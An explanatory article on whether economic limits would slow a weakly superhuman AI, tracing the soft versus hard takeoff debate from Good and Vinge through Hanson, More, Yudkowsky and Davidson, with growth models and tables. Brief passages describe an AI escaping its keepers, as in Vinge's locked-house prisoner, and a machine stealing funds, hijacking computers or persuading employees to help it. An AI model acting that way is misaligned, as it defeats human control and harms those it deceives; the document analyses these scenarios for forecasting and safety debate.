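# Soft versus hard takeoff: would economics restrain a weakly superhuman AI before a breakthrough?

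## What soft takeoff, hard takeoff and weakly superhuman mean

In artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff means the passage from machines roughly as able as people to machines far beyond them. A soft takeoff lasts years or longer, and people could argue afterwards about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff happens in a very short time, perhaps days, without obvious warning. Both terms were current by the late 1990s, and people were already asking what would happen if the first machines to pass human ability did so only by a little. Such machines would still need money, chips, electricity, customers and permission, all of which take time to get. These needs might hold them to a pace people could follow, or a discovery or a loop of AI improving AI might move them too far ahead for people to keep up before the limits mattered.

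The idea of runaway machine intelligence goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good expected these machines to design all later ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" to leave human intelligence far behind.

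Good did not say how long the intelligence explosion would take. His argument starts with a machine that already far surpasses the cleverest person at everything. A machine slightly better than a skilled engineer does not meet that definition, and much of the later dispute is about whether such a machine could start the same explosion.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularised the name Singularity for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) also divided superhuman minds into two kinds, while arguing against the hope that people could safely confine one. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind that runs much faster. Vinge compared it to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have nearly two years of thinking time for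 each minute of the captors' time, and would sooner or later think of a way out. Strong superhumanity would be more than a faster human-equivalent mind. Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like, but he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life.

Five years later, Vinge applied the split to uploading, the proposed copying of a human brain into a computer. In *Singularity*, a contribution to an e-mail discussion organised by the economist Robin Hanson, Vinge (1998) remarked that the most conservative version of uploading would give only weak superhumanity as the uploads' clocks sped up. The uploaded people would look superhuman to everyone outside, but they "would not become much greater within themselves", and even immortality would not take them beyond the original human design.

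People also use "weakly superhuman" in a sense Vinge did not intend, for a machine that thinks at an ordinary pace but somewhat better than people do, like a chemist a little more able than any living chemist. From here on, the term covers machines that think the way people do, but faster, somewhat better or in large numbers of copies. A strongly superhuman machine can think in ways that no group of people could match, however much time they had. Grouping speed, numbers and modest superiority together makes sense for an economic question, because each amounts to a larger or better supply of skilled labour, and skilled labour needs other things to work with.

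The border between weakly and strongly superhuman is blurry. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a human still counts as weakly superhuman on this definition, and Vinge used the example of the locked house to argue that even this kind could be more than its keepers could handle.

### Soft and hard takeoff

In the same 1998 message Vinge sorted the future into three outcomes for planning purposes: the Singularity does not happen (or nobody can recognise it), or there is a hard takeoff, or there is a soft one. He then ranked particular scenarios from most to least probable, while calling it "really foolish" to bet:

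1. A very hard takeoff out of "fine-grained" distributed systems, meaning great numbers of small linked computers.
2. No Singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, in which tools or biology make people themselves smarter, tied with "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines gradually grow into one larger organism.

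Metaman was Vinge's gentle case. He recalled someone in the audience at a 1982 conference saying it had already happened centuries ago. He thought amplification might be slow to develop and then explosive once it arrived. Vinge attached no probabilities to his ranking, so it shows little more than which way he leaned.

His runner-up was the failure of software. In his replies to the other participants, Vinge sketched a joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Going from a million units of hardware to a trillion would then only double what the software could do. Vinge did not claim the law was true, but he suggested that if the builders of very powerful systems moved from deterministic programs to unpredictable, more biological methods, the world was probably heading for the Singularity. That shift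 has happened, as the leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that acquire their abilities in training rather than from rules written by programmers. This is evidence against the outcome in which nothing happens, but it doesn't favor either soft or hard takeoff.

In a talk, Vinge (2005) gave the definitions that have lasted. A soft takeoff is spread over years, and people might not even agree on when it started or finished. A hard takeoff takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and has no obvious precursors. Each definition thus covers both duration and warning. It was the lack of warning that frightened him. He compared the onset of a hard takeoff to that of an avalanche or an earthquake, quite possibly beyond any rational planning, and imagined it starting as the side effect of an innocent experiment or at the climax of an arms race. He saw many reasons to be hopeful about soft takeoffs.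 He had told the 1998 critics much the same: a slow transition "would be ever so much safer, and I hope for one", although he expected a very fast one.

Vinge expected a fast takeoff because a similar speed-up had happened before. Natural selection tries out variations in the world, one generation at a time. People can work through possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Machines that did this even faster would bring another such speed-up.

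Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, thought timing was the central issue left in the debate. He wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that almost anything might happen in a billion years, whereas Vinge expected such change within a few years. Hanson read the argument as a claim that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors doing the thinking, and he cited two facts against it. Progress sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. Computers became vastly faster during the twentieth century, but the rate of progress did not increase much, at least by economists' usual measures.

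The fact about brains seems stronger, since it shows that something other than processor speed can determine the pace. The fact about computers is easier to discount, because those machines did calculations for researchers and left the judgement to people. They were therefore poor evidence about machines that could supply the judgement too. Still, Hanson was right that Vinge's analogy gave no rate, and without one nobody can derive "100 hours" from "faster".

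### A slow stage and then a fast one

A single history could include one period resembling soft takeoff and another resembling hard takeoff. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described such a history in 1998. In his first stage, the Horizon, minds better than human in at least one area begin to complicate history. Progress accelerates, wealth grows and social bonds break down, possibly for a generation. The second stage, the Transcend, begins once someone has written an AI that can improve itself. Smarter minds then build still smarter minds in a feedback loop. Yudkowsky thought this entire stage could take a fraction of a second.

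To keep the stages apart, Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity*, divided the Horizon into "Speed Phases", each with a characteristic doubling time: eons for hunter-gatherers, millennia for farmers, centuries after the printing press, a few decades for industry, and a few years or months for a phase still to come. He placed corporations in the Horizon, even though they have some abilities no human has. He added that if a superintelligence no smarter than an ordinary corporation runs a thousand times faster, a year of technological progress can happen every few hours (nearly nine, by the arithmetic). Such a machine would be only weakly superhuman, but its speed alone, without any feedback, would produce something close to a hard takeoff.

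The stages differ in how long each cycle of the loop takes. In another message Yudkowsky called the enhancement of human intelligence a "Slow Horizon", because technology must first improve minds and those minds must then improve the technology. An AI that improves AI needs only one step. The surgical methods he had in mind for enhancing humans needed years of lead time and, to be really effective, had to begin in infancy, so one cycle would take most of a childhood.

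His *Singularity Analysis* predicts that the slow stage will end at the design of the AI's own architecture, where a self-improving AI will probably get stuck, and that once it breaks through "it will go all the way". This is a breakthrough in the strict sense, a single advance that produces a large jump in ability rather than another step on a trend.

A takeoff lasting a fraction of a second seems implausible for AI as engineers now build it, because training a new leading model takes weeks or months in a large data centre. But that doesn't rule out a breakthrough after a period of restraint. If events can happen in that order, years in which money, hardware and customers visibly slow AI down would be weak evidence that they always will.

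### Three questions inside one word

After 1998 the definitions multiplied. Matthew Barnett's catalogue of 2020, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, lists about a dozen, and their authors were often measuring different things. Most of the confusion clears up once three questions stand apart:

- How long does the passage take?
- Does it contain a jump?
- Does the wider economy change before it ends?

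A six-month transition is too slow for Vinge's hard takeoff and too quick for his soft one. It counts as hard under LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff*, which gives hard takeoffs a range of minutes to months. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose scheme Barnett records, would call it moderate, and he reserves "slow" for decades or centuries. For cases in this gap, the number of months is more useful than "soft" or "hard". The endpoints need stating too, because a count that starts at "useful to researchers" will be longer than one that starts at "as good as the best researchers".

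**Jumps.** According to Barnett, the researcher Katja Grace measures a discontinuity by the number of years of past progress it equals. If test scores have been rising by two points a year and one new system adds twenty, the jump equals ten years of progress. Because this measure compares the jump with the previous trend, the result can be large or small however long the whole transition takes. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* points out that a fast transition may be continuous and a slow one discontinuous.

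A commenter on the essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* gives an example of a takeoff that is both fast and smooth. Suppose AI improves only because developers use more computing power, and the first AI able to transform society takes 3 × 10³³ operations to train, while a far superhuman one takes 10³⁴. That is just over three times as much, so developers might get from one to the other in a year without any surprises. The essay criticizes the use of "slow" to mean "smooth", and adds that a smooth takeoff may well come sooner, because AI starts helping with AI research earlier.

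**The economy.** Suppose a company spends three years taking its AI from human level to far beyond, entirely inside its own laboratories. Measured by time alone, this would be a soft takeoff, but world output would hardly have changed and customers would have had no influence over the AI. The same commenter thinks something like this is fairly likely if AI can improve through software alone and nobody deliberately slows down. In that case, global growth might not reach even 25% a year before very superhuman AI exists. Other writers define takeoff by economic change. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for example, asks whether world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

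The answers tend to go together. A transition of 100 hours leaves no time for factories or laws to change, while one that needs new chip plants and power stations will be slower and will show up in economic figures before it is complete. But the link is loose, so an argument about one question does not settle another. The economic case for restraint is mostly about how long the transition takes. It can be correct about the years in which machines are weakly superhuman and still fail to account for a jump at the end of them.

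### Doubling time, bottlenecks and substitution

Arguments about restraint lean on three ideas from the study of growth.

Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to become twice as large. Gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, doubles in about 23 years if it grows at 3% a year. At 30% a year it doubles in about 2.6 years. Economists who write about AI use "explosive" for growth above 30% a year, which is about ten times the recent rate. The doubling time stays constant if the percentage growth rate does. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, growth is faster than exponential. The equations of self-improvement are largely about whether AI research could cause this.

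A bottleneck is an input in short supply that limits the whole output, however plentiful the other inputs are. For example, a research project might take 100 days, with 90 spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for an experiment to run. If the thinking becomes a thousand times faster, the 90 days shrink to about two hours, but the project still takes just over 10 days, so the research is only about ten times faster. Yudkowsky's sped-up corporation makes a year of progress in nine hours only if its work never has to wait for something slower, such as an experiment.

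The example assumes that no amount of thought can replace the experiment, which is an extreme case. Elasticity of substitution is the number economists use for how easily one input can stand in for another. Formally it is the percentage by which users shift the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. Near zero, each input is indispensable. A common formula for output $Y$ from thinking $T$ and experiments $E$, with equal weights, is

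$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}T^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \text{elasticity} = \frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

Start with one unit of each, which gives an output of one. Then raise thinking a thousandfold and leave experiments alone:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output afterwards |
|---|---|
| Unlimited (either input will do) | about 500 |
| 1 | about 32 |
| 0.5 | about 2 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 |

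At an elasticity of 0.5, even infinite thinking could not push output past 2. At an elasticity of 1, output has no ceiling, though it grows much more slowly than the amount of thinking. Much of the disagreement about takeoff therefore depends on this elasticity, which few people in the 1998 debate mentioned. The elasticity also tends to rise over time, because people find ways around shortages. A laboratory that needs to run an experiment this month may have a good simulation of it in five years, and a very capable AI would presumably be looking for one.

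## The argument that capital and slow partners would hold back a superhuman machine

In 1998 Hanson and the philosopher Max More each argued in detail that shortages outside the machine would set the pace of takeoff. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, including More and Hanson himself. More was an early advocate of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow human limits. He argued that even a superhuman machine would have to work at other people's speed. In another paper that year, Hanson calculated how productive investment would have to become before the world economy could grow explosively. Both men expected very capable machines and did not object to them, but they disagreed with Vinge about the speed of takeoff.

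### A fast mind among slow partners

More found two assumptions in Vinge's picture. One is that superintelligence follows quickly and almost automatically from human-level AI. The other is that once it exists, everything changes within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

More disputed the first assumption. He granted that weak superhumanity would probably come easily, because it takes only faster hardware, but he argued that a sped-up human-level mind would have the same limited imagination as a slow one and the same trouble with long chains of reasoning. It would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. If it tried to make minds smarter, it would face a problem that human-level minds have studied for a long time without producing a smarter human. He added that a community of people can already match one fast thinker by dividing the work. He thought enormous improvements in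 intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. In *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), he replied that the record of human scientists is a poor guide because, unlike a program that understands programming, a brain cannot rewrite its own design. He added that the label "human-equivalent" is misleading, because an AI with every human ability would also have the speed and accuracy of ordinary software, which would put it well past human level. Both points seem right as far as they go. Engineers can edit, copy and test software in ways that are impossible with a brain. But More's remark about waiting for experiments still applies, because even a program that can rewrite itself has to test whether the new version is better.

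Yudkowsky replied in part that the first AI able to improve itself might be so crude that it needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. If it then learned to think as efficiently as a brain, its old level of intelligence would take up only 1% of its hardware, and it could use the other 99% without buying anything. Capital would have restrained the AI only before the improvement. Yudkowsky also described the opposite case, in which the programmers are efficient from the start. The AI then has no spare hardware and could stay near human level while computers double in power two or three times. He guessed that such a delay could last ten years at most, but gave no calculation.

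More's case against the second assumption is the economic one. It holds even if a far superhuman machine appears overnight:

1. To change anything outside itself, the machine has to work with other agents, including people, companies and other machines.
2. It therefore needs plenty of money, and it needs those others to cooperate.
3. Unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) already exist, physical changes take time, however good the plans are.
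4. Large organisations alter their habits slowly. Businesses used computers for decades before the productivity figures showed much benefit.
5. So the machine works mostly at the pace of slower organisations. As it becomes part of the economy it speeds everything up, but only fractionally.

More summarized his view as "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity". By a surge he meant change that is very fast by historical standards but has no sudden break.

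His historical evidence in 1998 was the slow payoff from computers. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), a published exchange, returned to it. More dated the payoff to the mid-1990s, when companies reorganised their work around the new machines. He added that steel mills, electricity, the telephone and the Internet had also taken decades to have widespread effects. As a business adviser, he had seen projects to install software for managing customer relations fail, often because nobody had changed the procedures or the staff's incentives, even though the software worked. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for forecasts of accelerating technology, answered that adoption is speeding up too, and cited how long various inventions took to reach a quarter of the American population. That is a fair reply about consumer goods, but a hospital or a bank cannot absorb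 new software as easily as a household can buy a telephone, because it has to reorganise its work.

A better reason to doubt the comparison is that office computers needed people to redesign the work around them, while a machine as able as a good manager could do much of the redesigning itself if the firm allowed it to. That would shorten the lag somewhat, but the firm's permission is one of the sources of delay More had in mind.

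More admitted that he had no formal way to model these brakes. He thought they might delay the transition by a couple of years, or perhaps twenty. He also expected them to weaken near the end, once technology could change human thinking and emotion directly and people understood social processes much better. He suggested that Kurzweil's curves might overstate early progress and understate progress in the last stages. So even More's account is compatible with early friction followed by a much faster finish. More returned to the subject in 2025 with the essay "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in *Extropic Thoughts*.

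### What the Surge depends on

More stated two of his conditions: there are only a few superintelligences, and robotics has not advanced ahead of them. He seems to rely on others that he mentioned only in passing or not at all.

The assumption about the number of machines is the least secure. An AI is a program, and anyone with suitable hardware can run another copy, so the number of copies depends on the supply of chips and electricity. More considered this case and thought that millions of fast minds working together would bring "impressively swift improvements" without a radical break. But having many machines also reduces the need for human partners. Anders Sandberg, another of the thirteen, asked how small a group could keep developing technology indefinitely without outside help. He argued that a small group cannot get far ahead in everything because it lacks specialists, and hiring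 them would make it a large group. He guessed that the minimum was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. A few million copies with different training would reach the lower end of that range.

Copies of the machine can also run a thousand ten-day experiments side by side if they have a thousand laboratories, though they can't make any one of them finish sooner. The shortage then shifts from minds to equipment, which costs money.

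The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued in the debate that anyone who raced ahead would still depend on the rest of humanity for physical power. Vinge disagreed, and both he and Yudkowsky expected superhuman beings to have their own infrastructure soon. Yudkowsky thought the AI's rapid climb would end at a level high enough to build what he called "rapid infrastructure", so the robots wouldn't have to exist first because the AI would invent them. In another message he put the wait between a superhuman AI and the Singularity at anything from an hour to a year, while admitting to only an amateur's grasp of the engineering. Existing factories and laboratories would have to make the first new machines at their existing speed. If those machines could then make more of themselves, More's third step would no longer hold and the physical world could change quickly.

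More also wrote as if the machine would get its money and help through ordinary business deals. Vinge's prisoner in the locked house could escape without the captors' consent, using a plan they had failed to foresee. A machine that could steal funds, take over other people's computers or talk employees into helping it would be held back much less by lack of money, though it would still have to wait for physical processes such as concrete setting.

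The argument holds only if the slower organisations that More called "dominant" stay dominant. When an old company can't reorganise, a new one sometimes takes its customers. If companies run largely by machines can do this across many industries, the economy could speed up before the old firms reform. The new firms would still have to buy from older suppliers, connect to the same electricity grid and apply for the same permits, so the gain in speed would be greatest in industries that depend least on these.

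More's most important concession about a breakthrough, made only briefly, is that purely intellectual advances "may be less constrained" than physical and organisational ones. Research on AI software is close to purely intellectual. Its experiments run on computers, it needs no customers while it is under way, and the organisation doing it may already own the hardware. More's argument therefore gives good reasons to expect that a new superhuman machine could not remake the world's industry in a week, but much weaker reasons to expect that a weakly superhuman machine could not become a strongly superhuman one inside a laboratory.

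### Hanson's model of investment

More's argument contains no quantities, but Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, supplied some for the world economy. Hanson defined capital as anything that helps to make what people want, including a factory, an invention or a musician's skill. A machine that did skilled work would therefore be capital. Some capital makes goods for use now and some makes more capital, and growth depends on how much is used to make more capital and on the return it earns.

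Three of the model's four equations tie growth to saving and returns:

$$r = p + a\,g, \qquad r = i\,A, \qquad g + n = s\,A.$$

The symbols, with Hanson's values for 1995, are:

- $r$ is the real market rate of return, 5% a year.
- $p$ is the discount rate, the return people want merely for waiting, 3% a year.
- $g$ is the growth rate of consumption per person, 2% a year.
- $a$ is aversion to risk, about 1. It measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.
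- $A$ is the full yearly return on invested capital after wear and tear, counting benefits to everyone, 10%.
- $i$ is what Hanson called internality, the fraction of that return which the investor gets, 50%.
- $n$ is the growth rate of world population, 1.4% a year.
- $s$ is the share of the world's capital devoted to making more capital, 34%.

The first equation gives the return investors demand. People who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now, so they want a higher return when growth is faster. With $a$ equal to 1, each extra percentage point of growth adds a point to the return they want. The second equation gives the return they receive, which is only part of what their investment produces, because others copy inventions and benefit in other ways. The third is an accounting identity in which total economic growth equals the share reinvested multiplied by the return on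 it. The 1995 figures fit all three. Investors want 3% plus 2%, or 5%, and they receive half of 10%, also 5%. Total growth is 34% of 10%, or 3.4%, made up of 1.4% population growth and 2% growth per person.

In the fourth equation, $A = A(s)$, the return depends on the share reinvested, and technology determines how. Hanson did not specify the function's exact form.

Setting the first two equations equal and using the third to remove $g$ gives

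$$A = \frac{p - a\,n}{i - a\,s}.$$

This is the return that investment must yield before people will reinvest a given share $s$. On the 1995 values the top of the fraction is 1.6%, and the bottom is 0.5 minus $s$. As $s$ approaches one half, the bottom shrinks towards zero and the required return shoots up:

| Share reinvested, $s$ | Required return, $A$ | Market return, $r$ | Total growth, $g+n$ | Growth per person, $g$ |
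|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% (1995) | 10% | 5% | 3.4% | 2% |
| 42% | 20% | 10% | 8.4% | 7% |
| 45% | 32% | 16% | 14.4% | 13% |
| 47.5% | 64% | 32% | 30.4% | 29% |
| 49% | 160% | 80% | 78.4% | 77% |

The last column is calculated from the accounting equation as $g = sA - n$. Hanson's paper also gives the formula $g = s(p-n)/(i-as)$, but on the 1995 figures this gives 3.4%, the growth rate of the whole economy. The formula for growth per person is $(ps - in)/(i - as)$, which gives the correct 2%.

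Explosive growth, above 30% a year, would thus need a return of more than 60% a year, over six times the 1995 level. The first two equations are enough to show why. Together they give $g = (iA - p)/a$, so growth per person is half the return on capital, less three points. Human impatience therefore matters a good deal at ordinary growth rates but very little at explosive ones. If people became more patient and $p$ fell from 3% to 2%, growth per person at any given return would be only one point higher.

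The share reinvested can't be raised at will, either. When $s$ nears $i$, almost all of any increase in the return only compensates investors for the faster growth it causes, since people who expect to be much richer soon require a much higher return to save. Hanson concluded that the economy has two modes. In the slow mode, better technology mostly raises the share that people reinvest and hardly changes the return. In the fast mode, the share is near its ceiling, and better technology raises returns and speeds up growth.

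Hanson used historical data to judge how far the world had moved towards the fast mode. He estimated that the share reinvested, as a fraction of its ceiling, was 13% in 1750, 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. Extending this line reaches 100% in about 2150, so he thought the accumulation of all new technologies might produce explosive growth in roughly a century and a half. The line has four points, and he warned that the growth figure behind the first, from just two countries, was very crude. He also chose his value of 50% for internality "somewhat arbitrarily". That choice affects the individual returns and shares in the table but not the historical fractions, because each fraction, $s/i$, equals total growth divided by the market return, and neither depends on $i$.

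The model also requires the discount rate to exceed population growth (when $a$ is 1), or the curve loses its shape. The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, evidently by mistake. Investment must also benefit outsiders on balance, so that $i$ is below 1. If investors profit mainly by taking business from one another, $i$ can exceed 1, and then the economy never reaches the steep part of the curve, whatever share is reinvested. An AI race in which companies spend heavily to win each other's customers could therefore be very profitable for the winner and still do little for world growth.

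All of this concerns the world economy, but one laboratory can make its software far better without visibly changing gross world product. Hanson's return of more than 60% is therefore a condition for explosive economic growth, and a machine could become strongly superhuman without meeting it.

### Why a very profitable technology may not be enough

In Hanson's model, $A$ is the return on the worst project that anyone actually undertakes, not the return on the best new technology, because the worst project determines what the last investor earns. A new technology could have some uses that return 500% a year, but if the worst project still returns 10%, growth stays where it was.

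Hanson argued that excellent projects don't raise the average return because races to be first use up the excess. Hardly anyone holds a long-term right to a kind of investment that nobody has tried yet. Suppose a project would return 40% a year if everyone waited until the technology was ready, and investors will accept 5%. Someone starts as soon as 5% looks likely, because waiting means losing to a rival. The project then happens while it is still expensive and difficult, and most of the extra value is lost. Hanson's example was Microsoft, whose control of personal-computer operating systems gave it many attractive investments in the 1990s. Competitors had earlier raced for that position, which was then open, and had spent more on it because they could foresee the prize.

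Hanson limited the argument with the words "If anticipated", since investors can race only towards something they see coming. A soft takeoff gives them years to do so. A discovery with no obvious precursors would catch them unprepared, and whoever made it could keep the excess return until others caught up. The race argument is therefore strongest against an AI boom that everybody expects and has little force against a breakthrough.

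Bottlenecks are harder to escape. To improve even the worst investment in the world, a technology has to improve nearly every form of capital, and Hanson listed what most production needs: land, raw materials, energy, specialised workers and machines, information, places to dump waste, distribution and advertising, courts, and permission from regulators. A great improvement in one of these usually improves the final product only slightly. If electricity cost almost nothing to generate, he wrote, the short-term effect would be minor, because consumers pay mostly for moving the electricity. Similarly, computer hardware prices fell fast, but the cost of training people who understood both computers and a particular business did not. Hanson thought it unlikely that any single new technology could quickly push the world into the fast mode, and he challenged anyone who disagreed to explain in standard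 economic terms how a technology would meet his conditions.

Machines that can do skilled work in general are the obvious candidate. Several entries on his list are partly or wholly human labour, including the specialised workers, the advertising and the courts. By the standard figures he used, people receive about two thirds of all income, and capital other than human skill receives about a third. A technology that could replace most human labour would affect almost every project, including the worst. It would not supply land or copper, or remove the need for permits. Whether the remaining third is enough to hold growth down depends on how easily machine labour can substitute for it. The 1998 model cannot show this because it lumps all capital together.

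### Ideas that arrive faster than society can use them

The programmer Hal Finney questioned whether economic growth was the right measure. He thought existing equipment and human conservatism might lead to a new kind of economy, in which laboratories produce ideas far faster than society can absorb them. Some people would push ahead as fast as they could, some would hang back, and others would try to hold everything together. Finney called the resulting strain "social shear" and noted that such strain in materials often ends in a sudden break.

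Hanson answered that there had always been far more ideas than anyone could carry out, and that the rate at which people could absorb changes had long been one of the limits on growth. If that is right, a much larger supply of ideas would not produce a proportional increase in growth, which supports More's Surge. But Hanson's reply concerns the economy, and Finney's worry was partly about the laboratories. A stock of unused designs for better pumps is harmless, but designs for a better AI matter more, because the laboratory that thought of them can use them without waiting for society to absorb anything. Damien Sullivan, another participant, imagined human beings dissolving into an inhuman soup of thinking abilities while an economist noticed only a modest rise in output.

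Finney also argued that if the world's computing power kept growing at its current rate, it would overtake the total brainpower of humanity in a few decades, and then exceed it by factors of thousands and millions. If programs could solve problems as well as people do, problem-solving might grow in proportion. Hanson thought this a plausible way to think about growth, but said that it implied a doubling time of perhaps two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge. It is too slow for Vinge, whose transition takes days, but doubling every two years is still growth of about 41% a year, well above the threshold for explosive growth. Hanson's own equations imply that this would require a return of about 85% on the worst investment in the world. Finney and Hanson disagreed with Vinge about the length of the transition much more than they disagreed with each other about whether something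 extraordinary could happen.

Yudkowsky objected to any use of historical growth rates. Once AIs can affect the speed of research, he wrote, "you are no longer dealing with the _human_ progress curve". He had illustrated the point with a calculation about computers designing faster computers, which he did not offer as a forecast. The objection undermines Hanson's date of 2150, which extrapolates from two and a half centuries of human research and saving. But it does not affect his growth accounting, because the growth rate of an economy run by machines would still equal the share it reinvests multiplied by the return. Building a power station would also take as long as before, except to the extent that the machines found a faster way to do it.

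Hanson later took the possibility more seriously than his 1998 conclusion might suggest. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that a revolutionary speed-up in growth would require a remarkable new tool, and that machine intelligence at or above human level "would do nicely".

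## How growth changes when machines can do most work

Machine labour could speed up growth because investment would then increase the supply of workers as well as equipment. Today a company can order more lorries, but it usually has to hire engineers away from other employers, since a new engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and train. If factories could make machines that do the same work as engineers, the owners would spend part of the machines' output on more machines, and the workforce would grow as fast as investment allowed. Investment would therefore multiply the machines, whereas in More's argument the need for capital slowed the superhuman machine down.

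### Hanson's machine workers

Hanson worked out the consequences in the same year as the debate with Vinge. Hanson (1998) announced a first draft, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, that September. A later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard formula for output:

$$Y = A\,L^{0.25}\,K^{0.5}\,M^{0.02}, \qquad L = H + U.$$

$A$ is the general level of technology, $M$ is ordinary computers and $K$ is all other capital, including education. Labour $L$ is the sum of human work $H$ and work $U$ by machines that can replace people. At first these machines cost too much to use, so $U$ is zero. The elasticity of substitution between the inputs is 1, so a shortage of one input lowers output but never caps it. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. Hanson chose diminishing returns to keep his estimates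 conservative.

Once growth is steady, its rate is

$$g = \frac{\tau + h\,n + m\,d}{1 - 0.5 - m},$$

where $\tau$ is the yearly improvement in general technology (1%), $n$ is population growth (1.5%) and $d$ is the rate at which computer prices fall (about 35% a year, a halving every two years). The exponent on work that only people can do is $h$, and the exponent on everything computers do is $m$. Before machine workers become affordable, $h$ is 0.25 and $m$ is 0.02. Afterwards labour's 0.25 moves over to the computers, so $h$ is zero and $m$ is 0.27:

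$$\frac{1\% + 0.25 \times 1.5\% + 0.02 \times 34.7\%}{0.48} \approx 4.3\%, \qquad \frac{1\% + 0.27 \times 34.7\%}{0.23} \approx 45\%.$$

The economy goes from doubling every 16 years to every 18 months. The numerator of the growth-rate fraction rises because labour now gets cheaper at the same rate as computers. The denominator shrinks because investment can increase more of the inputs, so each round of reinvestment adds more to the next.

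Most of the increase comes from falling computer prices. If prices stopped falling, the second fraction would give 4.3%, the same growth rate as before the machines arrived. If they halved every four years, it would give about 25%. So Hanson's 45% requires both machines that can do people's jobs and hardware prices that keep falling as fast as they did in the 1990s. He also assumed that capital never wears out and that new machines are ready as soon as someone pays for them, which leaves out the building delays that More worried about.

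Some jobs might stay human, perhaps because customers want a real person to serve them. If these jobs account for 0.05 of labour's 0.25, the doubling time is 27 months instead of 18, and growth is still about 31% a year.

A more realistic version of the model has a range of job types, which computers take over one after another as they get cheaper. Suppose people's advantage over computers is three times greater in a job three quarters of the way along the range than in one a quarter of the way along. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, computers could go from doing 25% of job types to doing 75% in four years.

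Hanson also tried letting technology improve with production experience. Moving 0.009 of labour's exponent to the machines then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving 0.01 makes growth accelerate without reaching a steady rate. A model this sensitive to small changes isn't much use for forecasting, and Hanson kept to the less sensitive one.

### Earlier jumps in the growth rate

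In a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson also argued from history. He divided the human past into eras of roughly steady growth, measuring growth in the earliest by population.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings in the era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 so far |

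Each change of era took less time than the old economy needed to double. Hanson wrote that if another change followed this pattern, the world economy would soon double every week to every month. His figures give a slower range of about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). In an earlier paper, Hanson estimated that each era grew more than a hundred times faster than the last, and also put the next doubling time in weeks.

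Two past jumps in the growth rate are very little evidence for a third, and nobody measured economic output in the hunting era. The history is better evidence that growth rates can change enormously than of when they will. The printed article opens with Hanson expecting a third jump, but he wrote afterwards that his last draft had said only that one "may follow".

Hanson again pointed to machine labour as the cause of the next jump. Factories could turn out machine workers much faster than people can raise children, and he thought this alone could double or quadruple growth. The workers would also get cheaper as computing did, and heavier use of computers would make computers improve faster. He stressed that none of this requires the machines to become more intelligent. In his account, machines that match people at most mental tasks are enough for explosive growth, so weakly superhuman machines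 would not need a breakthrough to produce it.

Judged by its duration, this is still a soft takeoff for the first few years. Hanson calculated that if the next change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth. It might then grow a millionfold in another two years, doubling about every five weeks on average.

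### The case for explosive growth

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) concluded that economics does not rule out growth above 30% a year before 2100. World economic growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so the second tenfold increase took far less time than the first. A simple curve fitted to this history reaches infinite output by 2047. Davidson did not take that date literally, but he wanted to know why growth had sped up for so long and then stopped speeding up.

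His explanation is a feedback loop in which more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, people in the richest countries began having fewer children as they got richer, which broke the loop, and income per person there has grown at about 2% a year ever since. If AI can do people's work, including research, extra output can pay for more AI systems, which restarts the loop.

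Davidson also argued that most models economists built to explain steady modern growth produce explosive growth once capital can replace labour. He added that even someone who distrusts all such models knows the growth rate has risen greatly before, so 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another rise.

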